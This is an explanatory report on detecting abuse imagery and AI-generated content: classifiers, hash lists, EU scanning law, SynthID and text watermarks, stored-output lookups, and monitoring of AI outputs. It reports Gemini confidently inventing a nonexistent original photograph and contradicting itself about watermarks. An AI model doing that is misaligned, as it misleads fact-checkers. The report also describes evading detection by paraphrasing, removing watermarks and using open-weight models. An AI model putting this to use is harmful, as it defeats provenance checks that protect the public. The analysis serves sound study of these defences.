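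British law treats a realistic generated image like a photograph, so such a classifier can sort pictures by what they show, whether or not AI made them. It doesn't have to rely on the faint traces of generation that compression destroys. This should make it less vulnerable to distribution shift when a new generator appears, though generated images could still differ from the training images in ways that reduce its accuracy.

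The police need to know whether an image is a photograph or AI-generated, because a photograph may show a child who is still in danger. Companies rarely help with this. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated in their reports to NCMEC, whose own staff labelled 14 times as many. The IWF also warns of offenders who claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated, and a classifier that recognises abuse can't determine whether such a claim is true.

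Companies have published very little about how often these classifiers err. The main hints are the earlier figures from Yubo, where moderators took no action on 13% of flagged cases, and from LinkedIn, where reviewers rejected 44 files.

If a classifier had flagged all 44 of LinkedIn's rejected files and the 25 new abuse images that reviewers confirmed, its false-positive rate would have been very low, about one in 180,000, but only 36% of its flags would have been correct. At the same rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 53,000 of Microsoft's 9.6 billion files in 2024, twice the number of abuse items Microsoft identified. The real figures could be better or worse, because user reports or false matches may account for some of the 69 files. Neither company's figures measure how many new abuse images its tools missed.

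Outsiders can hardly fill this gap. To measure a detection rate, they would need abuse images that the classifier had not seen in training, which they can't lawfully collect. They could measure false positives on innocent photographs, but only with access to the classifier, and companies have good reason not to share a tool that offenders could study.

More data on false positives should arrive in early 2027. Under the EU's new rules on scanning private messages, companies are expected to publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology they use, but the recital describing these reports doesn't mention missed images.

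### From a flag to a list entry

Once a person confirms a classifier's flag, the company or a hotline can add the image's fingerprint to a list, and other services can find copies by matching. The classifier then has to find the image only once, and far fewer people have to look at it.

In the recirculation model, this raises the chance that an early upload leads to a listing. The benefit is greatest for images with a moderate number of copies. When *k* is 1, there are no later copies to catch, so only the classifier's detection rate matters.

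A classifier also tends to give copies of one picture similar scores, so if it misses the first copy, it will probably miss the others. Users and hotline analysts can still find and report these images, because people don't make the same errors as the classifier.

### The dispute over scanning in Europe

The EU is now deciding whether companies may search private messages for unlisted images. Its ePrivacy Directive has protected the confidentiality of webmail and messaging services since December 2020, so companies need an exemption to scan messages on them. The first exemption expired on 3 April 2026 because the EU's institutions could not agree to extend it. Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, had expressed grave concern about the lapse, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

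In July the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted a new temporary exemption, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). Its recitals give hash matching as an example of a technology for images and videos, and classifiers as an example for text and traffic data.

The permanent law has been under negotiation since 2022. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) sets out the positions recorded in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November:

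- At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming.
- Several others support searches for known and new images, and some for known images only.
- The European Parliament, by the Council presidency's account, would allow searches only for known images, only among specific users, and only with approval in advance.

The negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave out end-to-end encrypted messages. As of 2 December, they had not agreed on other important points, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), and they are due to meet again on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary exemption will continue to apply until 2028.

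Supporters of wider scanning argue that finding new images is more urgent than finding known ones, because a new image may show a child whom the police can still rescue, while the abuse in a listed image may have ended twenty years ago. Sexton says that tools for unknown material are becoming more effective and that giving them up would make it harder to intervene when a child is in immediate danger. Without them, an image shared only in private messages may never reach a list unless somebody in the conversation reports it.

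Opponents object to searching the messages of people who are not under suspicion. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), published on the website of a long-standing campaigner against the law. The Greens' lead negotiator in the Parliament argues that mass surveillance would not survive in court. Even the temporary exemption's recitals state that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users.

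The privacy objection applies to both matching and classifiers, but the objection about errors is much stronger against classifiers. A false flag can lead a stranger to look at a private picture of somebody's child, and these are the pictures a classifier is likely to get wrong. The companies' figures suggest that matching very rarely produces false flags, but there is too little public evidence to tell how often classifiers do.

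The Parliament would allow only matching in these targeted searches, which is a little odd judged on accuracy alone. A classifier's flags are most often correct where targets are common, as they would be among well-chosen suspects. If the tool from the earlier example, with its 1% false-positive rate, searched every file at Microsoft, about one flag in 4,000 would be correct. If it searched only suspects' files, and one in 100 of those showed abuse, about half its flags would be correct. Supporters of general scanning complain instead that the police often don't know whom to suspect until a scan finds something.

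### When the person in the picture supplies the fingerprint

Someone who fears an intimate picture will spread can sometimes get its fingerprint onto a list before anyone uploads the picture. StopNCII, a service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, computes the fingerprint on the person's device and shares it with participating companies, which look for matching uploads. The picture never leaves the device. In the recirculation model, matching could then catch even the first upload, so it could work when *k* is 1.

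NCMEC's Take It Down does the same for pictures of people under 18. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) report in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* that it received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 fingerprints in 2023. Services including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and OnlyFans use the fingerprints.

This works only if the person has the picture. A blackmailer may well have sent it to them, but a teenager whose classmates are sharing a generated fake may never have seen the file. The classmates can also generate another one, which would need its own fingerprint. The people who run the list see only fingerprints, so they can't check what anybody has submitted. A company therefore has to look at the matching upload to be sure that the picture belongs on the list.

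The fingerprints are also less private than users may think. Take It Down told users that nobody could recreate a picture from its fingerprint. To test this, Hawkes and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 celebrity photographs paired with their fingerprints, then had it recreate other photographs from their fingerprints. They did this for PDQ, which Take It Down uses, and for PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a simpler function. The network's pictures often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background, though they were not exact copies.

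A fingerprint contains far too little information to determine a whole photograph. The network fills in the rest from what it has learned about faces, so some of the detail in its pictures is guesswork. The test used portraits, and the results might be worse for pictures with more varied poses and settings. But a rough likeness could still identify or humiliate somebody, especially if the thief already suspects who it is.

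Hawkes and colleagues therefore recommend treating fingerprints almost as carefully as the pictures. They propose cryptographic matching, which would let a company check whether an upload is on the list without holding the list's fingerprints in readable form.

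## SynthID: putting a known signal into generated content

StopNCII can catch even the first upload of a picture because somebody fingerprints the picture before it spreads. A company that runs an image generator can similarly hide a signal, called a watermark, in every picture the generator makes. A new picture has no known original to match, but a detector can look for the watermark instead of having to recognise generated pictures in general.

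The best-known watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind launched for images in August 2023 and extended to text and video in 2024. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use it.

### Marking a picture

Google DeepMind's technical account, *SynthID-Image* (2025), describes two neural networks. An encoder alters the pixels of a finished picture too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder later checks for the alteration. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any generator, including other companies' generators.

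Engineers usually train the encoder and decoder together. They crop, resize or compress the marked images before passing them to the decoder, and adjust both networks when the decoder fails to detect the mark. The encoder learns to hide a signal that survives these edits. Ordinary detectors of synthetic images rely on accidental traces, which are often more fragile.

This durability helped expose a hoax in July 2026, when a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell circulated while he was largely out of public view after going to hospital. The watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

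### Marking text

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". A language model could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead.

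A simple scheme shows how somebody with the key can detect this. Before each new word, the software uses the key and the previous word to put half the vocabulary on a secret list, then nudges the model towards words on the list. People who write without the key will pick listed words about half the time. The detector recreates the list for every position and counts how many words were on it. If *g* of *n* words were, the count lies

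$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

Suppose 140 of 200 words were on their lists. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so *z* is 40 divided by 7.07, or 5.66. If the words are independent, only about one unmarked text in 130 million would have a count this high.

Repetition can break the independence assumption. A song might consist of one 20-word refrain sung ten times. If 14 of the 20 words happen to be on their lists, they will be there in every repetition, and the total will again be about 140 of 200. The chance of at least 14 out of 20 is about one in 17. A well-designed detector therefore counts a repeated phrase only once.

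SynthID's text watermark, a version of which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, replaces the list with a tournament. The software draws several candidates for the next word according to the model's usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. It pairs the candidates and gives each a 0 or a 1, computed from the key and the preceding words. The candidate with the higher number wins, and ties are broken at random. The software then pairs the winners and gives them new numbers, repeating this until one word remains. Winning words tend to have more 1s than chance would produce, but every candidate is a word the model might have chosen anyway.

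To detect the mark, software recomputes all the numbers and averages them. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives a simplified test for a text of *n* words and a tournament of *m* rounds, where $\bar g$ is the average:

$$z=\frac{\bar g-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{1/(4mn)}}$$

With 30 rounds, 200 words yield 6,000 numbers. An average of 0.53 would give a *z* of about 4.65. One unmarked text in 600,000 would score higher than that by chance.

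The tournament has no effect when the model has only one sensible choice. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", every candidate will be "Mathematica". The watermark is therefore weaker in factual passages and in most computer code. It may also be undetectable if Claude only corrects the grammar of something a person wrote, because Claude then chooses very few of the words.

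### A false-positive rate that can be calculated

The operator of a text watermark can choose a false-positive rate in advance. In the simple scheme, a threshold of 134 listed words out of 200 gives a rate just below one in a million. If marked texts have 70% of their words on the lists on average, the detector catches about 84% of them. In a million texts, 100 of them marked, it would correctly flag about 84 and falsely flag about one.

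A classifier's false-positive rate can only be estimated from samples. Pangram's lack of false positives, for example, ruled out only rates above about one in 3,200, and only for similar texts. A watermark's false-positive rate can be calculated without a sample of human writing, because the randomness comes from the key. Someone still learning English is no more likely than a novelist to choose listed words, so an unfamiliar writing style can't raise the false-positive rate as it can with a classifier.

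However, the calculation covers only coincidence, not a fault in the software or a stolen key. It also doesn't carry over directly to images, because a neural network reads the mark there, and engineers have to test how often the network responds to unmarked pictures.

Even a correct flag may not show what a teacher or editor wants to know. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the whole English essay will be watermarked, because Claude chose every English word.

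### Short and edited passages

OpenAI reports much weaker results for its own text watermark than those for the simple scheme. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. A token is a word or part of one, so these passages are about 150 words long. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

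Editing does so much damage partly because each word choice depends on the words before it. If the watermark combines its key with the previous two words, the detector can check a word only when that word and the two before it are unchanged. Changing a quarter of the words at random would then leave about 42% of the signal (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Detection would fall from 80% to about 16%, close to the 17% that OpenAI measured, though OpenAI's watermark may work differently.

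The two published rates also allow a rough estimate of what would happen with longer passages or a stricter threshold. The table assumes that the signal per token is equally strong in every passage and that a passage's overall signal, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of its length.

| Passage | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Detected at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
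| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% (measured) | 6% |
| 200 tokens, a quarter of words changed | 17% (measured) | less than 0.1% |
| 1,000 tokens, unedited | more than 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens, a quarter of words changed | 77% | 5% |

In real text, the model has more choice of words in some passages than in others, so actual rates would be less extreme. Still, a watermark like this looks useful for a long, unedited report. It looks nearly useless for a short comment, at least where AI text is so rare that a 1% false-positive rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones.

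### When the checker finds nothing

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its detector to the public at SynthID.com, where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can check a file. According to Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, the site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the detector can't catch every fake.

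Novak tested it with a picture made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, which isn't on that list. The site found no SynthID signal and reported that the picture was "unlikely" to come from a partner's AI, but that another company's tool might have made it. This was a good answer, though a hurried reader could easily think it meant the picture was real.

The absence of a watermark is usually weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose that half the pictures a fact-checker receives are fake, that SynthID partners' tools made 60% of the fakes, and that the mark survives in 90% of those. The detector will find a mark in 54% of the fakes. If it finds none in a picture, the chance that the picture is fake falls only from 50% to about 32%. It would fall even less if forgers avoided the partners' tools, as careful ones would.

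OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar limit in the company's own checker. If the tool finds no signal, it gives no definite result even on whether OpenAI's tools made the image, because the signals may have been lost.

### When the checker is wrong

Before SynthID.com opened, most people could check for the watermark only by asking Google's chatbot, Gemini, which added errors of its own. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a photograph that the White House had doctored to show an arrested activist crying. Gemini first attributed the picture to Google's AI. In a second test it called the picture authentic, and in a third it said Google's AI had not made it.

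Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, later found one way such contradictions can arise. Schenk, who co-founded the fact-checking site Lead Stories, uploaded a generated picture and a real photograph to the same chat, one after the other, and asked about the watermark each time. Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file, whichever came first, and did the same with videos. A real photograph could therefore get a false positive because somebody had checked a fake before it, an error that no calculation about secret keys would have predicted. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

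Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, investigated flags that are harder to interpret. It reported on 21 October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

The decoder may have detected a watermark where there was none. But somebody may also have used an AI tool to sharpen a real photograph or remove an object from the background, perhaps without telling the politician or realising that the tool would leave a mark. The flag would then correctly indicate AI editing but mislead anybody who took it to mean that the event never happened. The denials don't show which of these happened, and neither does the update, since Google could have changed the detection or the wording of the results. We also can't calculate a false-positive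 rate from the five flags without knowing how many unmarked images the tool had checked.

A watermark gives people less to examine than a Content ID match does. The detector can report that it found the signal, but it has no earlier version of the picture to compare with the flagged one unless the provider also stored its outputs. In Novak's experience with Gemini, the chatbot correctly identified a picture of Donald Trump on a golf course with the Texas politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot as generated. It then claimed that there was a real original photograph without the mascot, and gave a date and place for it. Novak could find no such photograph.

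### Cropped pictures from Meta

Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal, for pictures from its generator Muse Image. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, July 2026) describes a test by Reuters. Meta's detector recognised all 40 original pictures, but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size.

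Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal, although its website said the tool could identify cropped images. The test used only 40 pictures, so the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%. That is high for an edit anyone can make on a phone, often without meaning to hide anything.

How durable a watermark is depends on its design, and the same is true of fingerprints. PDQ fails on pictures cropped to about half their area, while SSCD still works well on them.

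Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none. That is a reasonable standard for labelling ordinary AI pictures, most of which nobody is trying to disguise. It is less reassuring for pictures meant to deceive, because their makers have a reason to try to get them into the 10% that are missed.

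### Signed records of origin

Many companies combine watermarks with C2PA, the standard for attaching signed records of origin to files. When a generator creates a picture, it writes a record that can include the tool and any later edits. The company computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and uses a private key to sign the record and the hash together. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the picture or the record since it was signed.

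A C2PA record is very hard to forge without the private key, and it can contain much more information than a watermark. But it is very easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and websites often discard metadata when they process an upload. Converting or re-saving a file can also remove the record. Somebody who wants to hide a picture's origin can delete it deliberately.

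OpenAI uses both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks for images, because a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture will lose its C2PA record but may keep its watermark. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to supported files that Claude creates or processes, and watermarks Claude's text. A valid C2PA record shows who signed the file and what they recorded about it, but not that the scene in a photograph happened as the caption describes, since a camera can sign a picture of a staged event.

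### Removal, forgery and models anyone can run

Someone can remove a text watermark by thoroughly rewriting the text, which replaces the marked word choices with new ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation among the ways a mark can disappear. For images, an attacker can try to disturb the hidden signal without visibly damaging the picture. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) notes that internet users have already built tools that they say remove SynthID.

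Public detectors help attackers as well as fact-checkers, because an attacker can alter a picture and check whether the mark is gone. Apple planned to hide match results from users partly to prevent this kind of testing. Anthropic's text detector is available only to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and OpenAI is also giving access to researchers first. Restricting access makes it harder for attackers to test whether they have removed a mark, but it also prevents most people who receive a suspicious text from checking it.

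A forged watermark could make a genuine photograph of a crime look AI-generated. Copying the watermark onto the photograph would take some skill, but a person could instead run the photograph through an AI editor that watermarks everything it processes. Anyone who concluded from that genuine watermark that the crime never happened would be wrong. So a watermark on a disputed photograph should prompt a search for an earlier copy.

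Watermarks also depend on people using software that adds them. When a company runs a model on its own servers, users can't switch off the company's watermarking. But many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the models on their own computer. A text watermark like SynthID's is usually part of the software that picks each word, and an image watermark may come from a separate encoder, so the user can leave either out.

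The way the software picks words can affect the watermark even on a company's own servers. Anthropic warns that six of its older Claude models may not reliably mark their text if a customer changes the settings that control how random the word choices are. Researchers are trying to train watermarks into a model's weights, but anyone with the weights can train the model further, which may weaken the mark.

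### The duty to mark AI output

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated text, images, video and sound in a form that machines can detect. Very short text is exempt, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The law included a transition period for systems launched before that date, and Anthropic has since added text watermarks to many of its older models.

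A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Anthropic signed it in July 2026 and puts the number of signatories at about 190. Google also signed in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Information Age lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among those that had agreed to the rules.

Companies are applying the duty to text in different ways. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI said in October that it would start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks and that developers using its programming interface could opt in. A detector may therefore find a watermark in a ChatGPT essay generated in Madrid but not in one generated in Toronto.

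The provider's duty to add a hidden mark is separate from a publisher's duty to tell readers. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, explains that the EU's disclosure duty for text generally covers only published text that informs people about matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. So a newspaper could lawfully print a reviewed, watermarked article without mentioning AI.

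Article 50 also covers open-source systems, but a legal duty on the developer can't stop an anonymous user from deleting the code that marks the output. The law is likely to work best on the large commercial services that most people use, and worst against people who intend to deceive.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU's rules. It requires providers of generative tools with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and sound, and to offer a free detector. It does not require them to mark text. Under a 2025 amendment, large online platforms will have to look for standard provenance data in uploads from 1 January 2027, show users what they find, and avoid knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to let users embed such data in the pictures they take, which could increase the number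 of genuine photographs with a signed record.

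## Storing every output: looking generated content up in a provider's own records

A company that runs a chatbot can recognise its text later without marking it, by keeping a copy of every answer and searching the copies when somebody asks about a suspicious text. Each copy serves as a reference file, like the recordings that labels deliver to Content ID, and is stored before the answer can spread. Ghosal and colleagues class both these lookups and watermarks as "prepared" methods, because the company has to act when its model generates the text.

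### Finding a paraphrase

Exact copies are easy to find. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested whether a lookup could also find reworded text. They first trained a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. They tried it on DetectGPT, a detector of that time that compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate on text from GPT-2 from 70.3% to 4.6%.

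A paraphrase keeps most of what the original says, so a search can still connect the two. Krishna and colleagues convert every stored output into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. They do the same for the text they want to check, *y*, and compare it with each stored output $y_i$:

$$\text{score}(y)=\max_i \frac{y\cdot y_i}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

An unaltered output scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. The lookup reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers also tried BM25, a standard search-engine method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The table shows detection rates for GPT-2's long answers to questions, with 9,000 outputs from three models in the store and a false-positive rate of 1%.

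| Method | Unaltered answers | Heavily paraphrased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by shared words (BM25) | 100% | 95.2% |
| Lookup by meaning | 100% | 75.4% |
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% |

Searching for shared words worked better than searching for similar meaning. Human-written answers to a question also resemble the stored ones in meaning, which probably required a higher threshold for a match. Names and unusual words are more distinctive, and paraphrasing often leaves them unchanged.

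Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once. Sadasivan and colleagues later found that their method of repeated paraphrasing also weakened lookups. Each round takes the text further from the stored copy, though it may also damage the meaning. The tested texts came from models released in 2022 or earlier, and today's rewriting tools may be harder to counter than DIPPER.

### As the store grows

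Krishna and colleagues then searched two much larger stores of generated passages, one in the style of old books and one in the style of Wikipedia. They again kept the false-positive rate at 1%.

| Passages in the store | Paraphrased book passages found | Paraphrased Wikipedia passages found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

A larger store of outputs produces more false matches at a given threshold, just as a longer list of abuse images does. To hold the false-match rate at 1%, the researchers had to tighten the threshold as the store grew, so the lookup missed more paraphrases.

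A popular chatbot produces far more text than this. Krishna and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month in 2023. If detection kept falling by the same amount each time the store grew tenfold, searching a month of output, at one text per visit, would find about 63% of Wikipedia paraphrases and 95% of paraphrased book passages. This is a long extrapolation from two collections, and real conversations could be easier or harder to tell apart. Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they used simple search methods that a company could improve. A teacher could also search only the weeks when students were writing an essay, which would leave fewer texts to compare.

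Storage is a smaller problem. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT's output would fill five terabytes a month. A hundred times that output would fill 6,000 terabytes a year, while Google's search index, by the figure they cite, takes up more than 100,000 terabytes.

Where AI text is rare, a 1% false-positive rate would again make nearly all the flags wrong. A company could avoid most of these errors by setting a threshold that only nearly exact copies meet, but it would then miss people who reword an answer.

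### Text that sounds human, and text that is too short

Krishna and colleagues argue that the impossibility bound doesn't apply to a lookup, because searching stored outputs doesn't depend on how human a text sounds. The bound limits a detector when human writing overlaps with what the model might write, but a lookup only has to separate human writing from what the model has actually written.

Suppose a million students ask a chatbot the same homework question, and that people and the chatbot both answer it by choosing at random between the same two equally good words at each position. No classifier could tell their answers apart. But a 50-word answer has about a quadrillion possible versions, so the chance that a student's own answer matches one of the million stored answers is only about one in a billion. A 20-word answer has about a million versions, and the chance rises to 61%.

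Short texts were also harder to detect in the experiments. When Krishna and colleagues searched two million stored texts using only the first 20 words of each paraphrase, BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases. Its detection rate began to level off at around 50 words. Length doesn't always help, because a task such as translating a simple sentence leaves little room for variation.

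### Human writing in the store

Models can recite text from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. If the provider stores that output, a lookup would attribute Lincoln's speech to AI. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to recognise such cases.

Text that users paste in may cause more trouble. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in her essay, the corrected version goes into the store and her original will match it. Somebody could also paste in a journalist's article and ask the chatbot to repeat it, which would have the same effect as a false registration in Content ID. The article's publication date would show that it came before the chatbot's copy, but an unpublished essay has no such date. The company could clear the student only if it had also kept the text she pasted in.

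Krishna and colleagues recommend storing prompts together with outputs, because otherwise someone could have a chatbot write a long text in pieces too short to match. But the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) says that companies that keep logs for detection must limit them to output data.

### What a store reveals

A match could give a teacher an earlier text to compare with the essay, which no AI-writing score provides. But that text is part of somebody's private conversation, so Krishna and colleagues recommend that the lookup answer only yes or no, that companies limit the number of searches, and that only trusted users such as teachers have access. A student accused because of a bare "yes" would have nothing to examine, unless the company's staff compared the texts on appeal.

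A lookup that answers only yes or no can still reveal private information. Someone who knew most of a private letter, but not the diagnosis in it, could submit versions with different diagnoses until a strict lookup reported a match.

Storing every output would also prevent users from exercising their right to have their data deleted, according to Puccetti's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the European Commission. Krishna and colleagues think that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to override deletion requests temporarily. They note that OpenAI already kept deleted chats for 30 days to monitor abuse, but that would be too short for an essay that a student submits at the end of term.

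The EU's code is closer to Puccetti's position. Its first draft required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields, but the final version makes them optional and says they are not sufficient on their own. A company that uses them must let users control what it logs and for how long, and must delete the logs once they have served their purpose. Someone who wants to deceive people could presumably use these controls to keep a fake out of the logs.

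Hawkes and colleagues showed that a neural network can recreate a rough likeness of a face from the image's fingerprint. Puccetti's suggestion that storing fingerprints instead of full content avoids these privacy problems is therefore too optimistic for pictures.

### Matching fingerprints without reading them

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* proposes a lookup in which nobody can read the stored fingerprints or the one being checked. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Several parties, such as an AI company and a regulator, each hold part of the key and must cooperate to decrypt anything.

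The AI company computes a 96-bit fingerprint of each generated picture and stores it in encrypted form. Someone checking a picture computes and encrypts its fingerprint on their own device. The server compares the encrypted query with every stored fingerprint, counts the differing bits, and combines the results into one encrypted answer. The key holders decrypt only that answer, which shows whether any stored fingerprint was close enough to count as a match.

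This protection makes the search very slow. A server with 56 processor cores took 0.137 seconds per stored picture, so a single query would take more than two minutes with 1,000 pictures and about 24 days with 15 million. An ordinary search engine uses an index to skip most entries, but skipping entries here would reveal something about the query. Many computers could share the work safely, because none of them could read the data. The design may still be impractical on a large scale, according to the paper, which suggests faster alternatives with weaker guarantees.

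False matches would also limit a very large store. The paper calculates its false-positive rates by assuming that each of the 96 bits is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a fingerprint may differ from a stored one in up to *t* bits, the chance that two unrelated pictures match is

$$p=\frac{1}{2^{96}}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{96}{k}$$

SynthID had marked roughly 100 billion files by May 2026. If a store held one fingerprint for each file and the lookup allowed eight differing bits, about one unrelated picture in five million would produce a false match. Allowing 16 differing bits would catch more heavily edited copies, but each unrelated picture would then produce about one false match on average. Real fingerprints would produce more false matches than these estimates, as NeuralHash did on faces, because their bits are not perfectly independent.

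A watermark avoids this problem because its detector looks for one signal, or one per creator, however many pictures exist.

### Tracing Sora videos

OpenAI built internal search tools for its video generator, Sora. For an early version, OpenAI's *Sora is here* described a tool that used "technical attributes of generations" to help verify whether a video came from Sora. When Sora 2 came out, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) made the stronger claim that reverse-image and audio search could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". The announcement gave no detection or false-positive rate and didn't state whether OpenAI kept whole videos or only fingerprints.

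In December 2025 a human rights organisation asked OpenAI about misleading Sora videos of immigration raids. OpenAI replied that it had internal systems for determining whether a video was its own, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid videos*.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's own ChatGPT, on Sora videos without visible watermarks. Each chatbot failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in between 78% and 95% of prompts. A journalist who asked ChatGPT about a Sora video could therefore get a wrong answer even if OpenAI's staff could have traced the video.

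OpenAI repeated its claim about reverse search in *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) and closed Sora on 26 April. The public checker it introduced in May accepts images and, since July, sound. The checker looks for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention a search of stored outputs. If a Sora video has lost its metadata and watermarks, tracing it now depends on whether OpenAI has kept its records of Sora outputs and the tools to search them.

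### Other companies and private computers

A lookup covers only the outputs of companies that take part. In Puccetti's description, a logging system labels any text it can't find as human-written, but the text could also have come from a company that keeps no records or doesn't share them.

Fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's checker in turn, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Running lookups company by company in this way would raise the chance of a false match. If ten companies each ran a lookup with a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, a text that none of them had generated would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false match.

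Companies that signed the EU's code have until 2 February 2027 to make their checkers work together. They can adopt a common standard for passing on queries, or put a readable signpost in the content that shows which checker to use. The signpost wouldn't help if somebody had removed it, and a lookup would be most useful for unmarked content. Puccetti suggests a central service that would first look for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating company.

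A lookup service could not cover a model that people run on their own computers, because the outputs never reach a company's records. Somebody could also use a private model to paraphrase a chatbot's answer, as Krishna and colleagues expected a sophisticated opponent to do. Puccetti notes that several models with published weights now perform about as well as closed ones, so a forger may lose little quality by using an open one.

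## Monitoring the outputs of AI systems

A company that runs an AI model often needs to know more about an output than which model produced it, such as whether some code copies an existing program, whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon, or whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software) did its job. Some of these checks resemble matching because a monitor can compare the output with something. In others, the monitor has to judge the output without a reference, as a detector of synthetic media does. Computer security researchers have worked with both kinds of check since the 1980s.

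### Signatures and anomalies

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network for attackers. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two approaches. Signature detection looks for behaviour already identified as an attack, such as the traces of a known break-in program. Anomaly detection learns what each user or computer normally does and flags anything unusual. Like PhotoDNA, signature detection struggles with cases that nobody has listed. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, but it may also flag an accountant who logs in at 3 a.m. before a tax deadline.

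Axelsson imagines an office whose computers record 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches both and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 will raise about one false alarm a day, so 66% of its alarms will be real. If the rate is one in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms will be real. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector with the lower false-positive rate caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms would fall from 66% to 58%. Based on studies of people who monitor power stations and factories, Axelsson thought staff would probably ignore a system if half its alarms were false.

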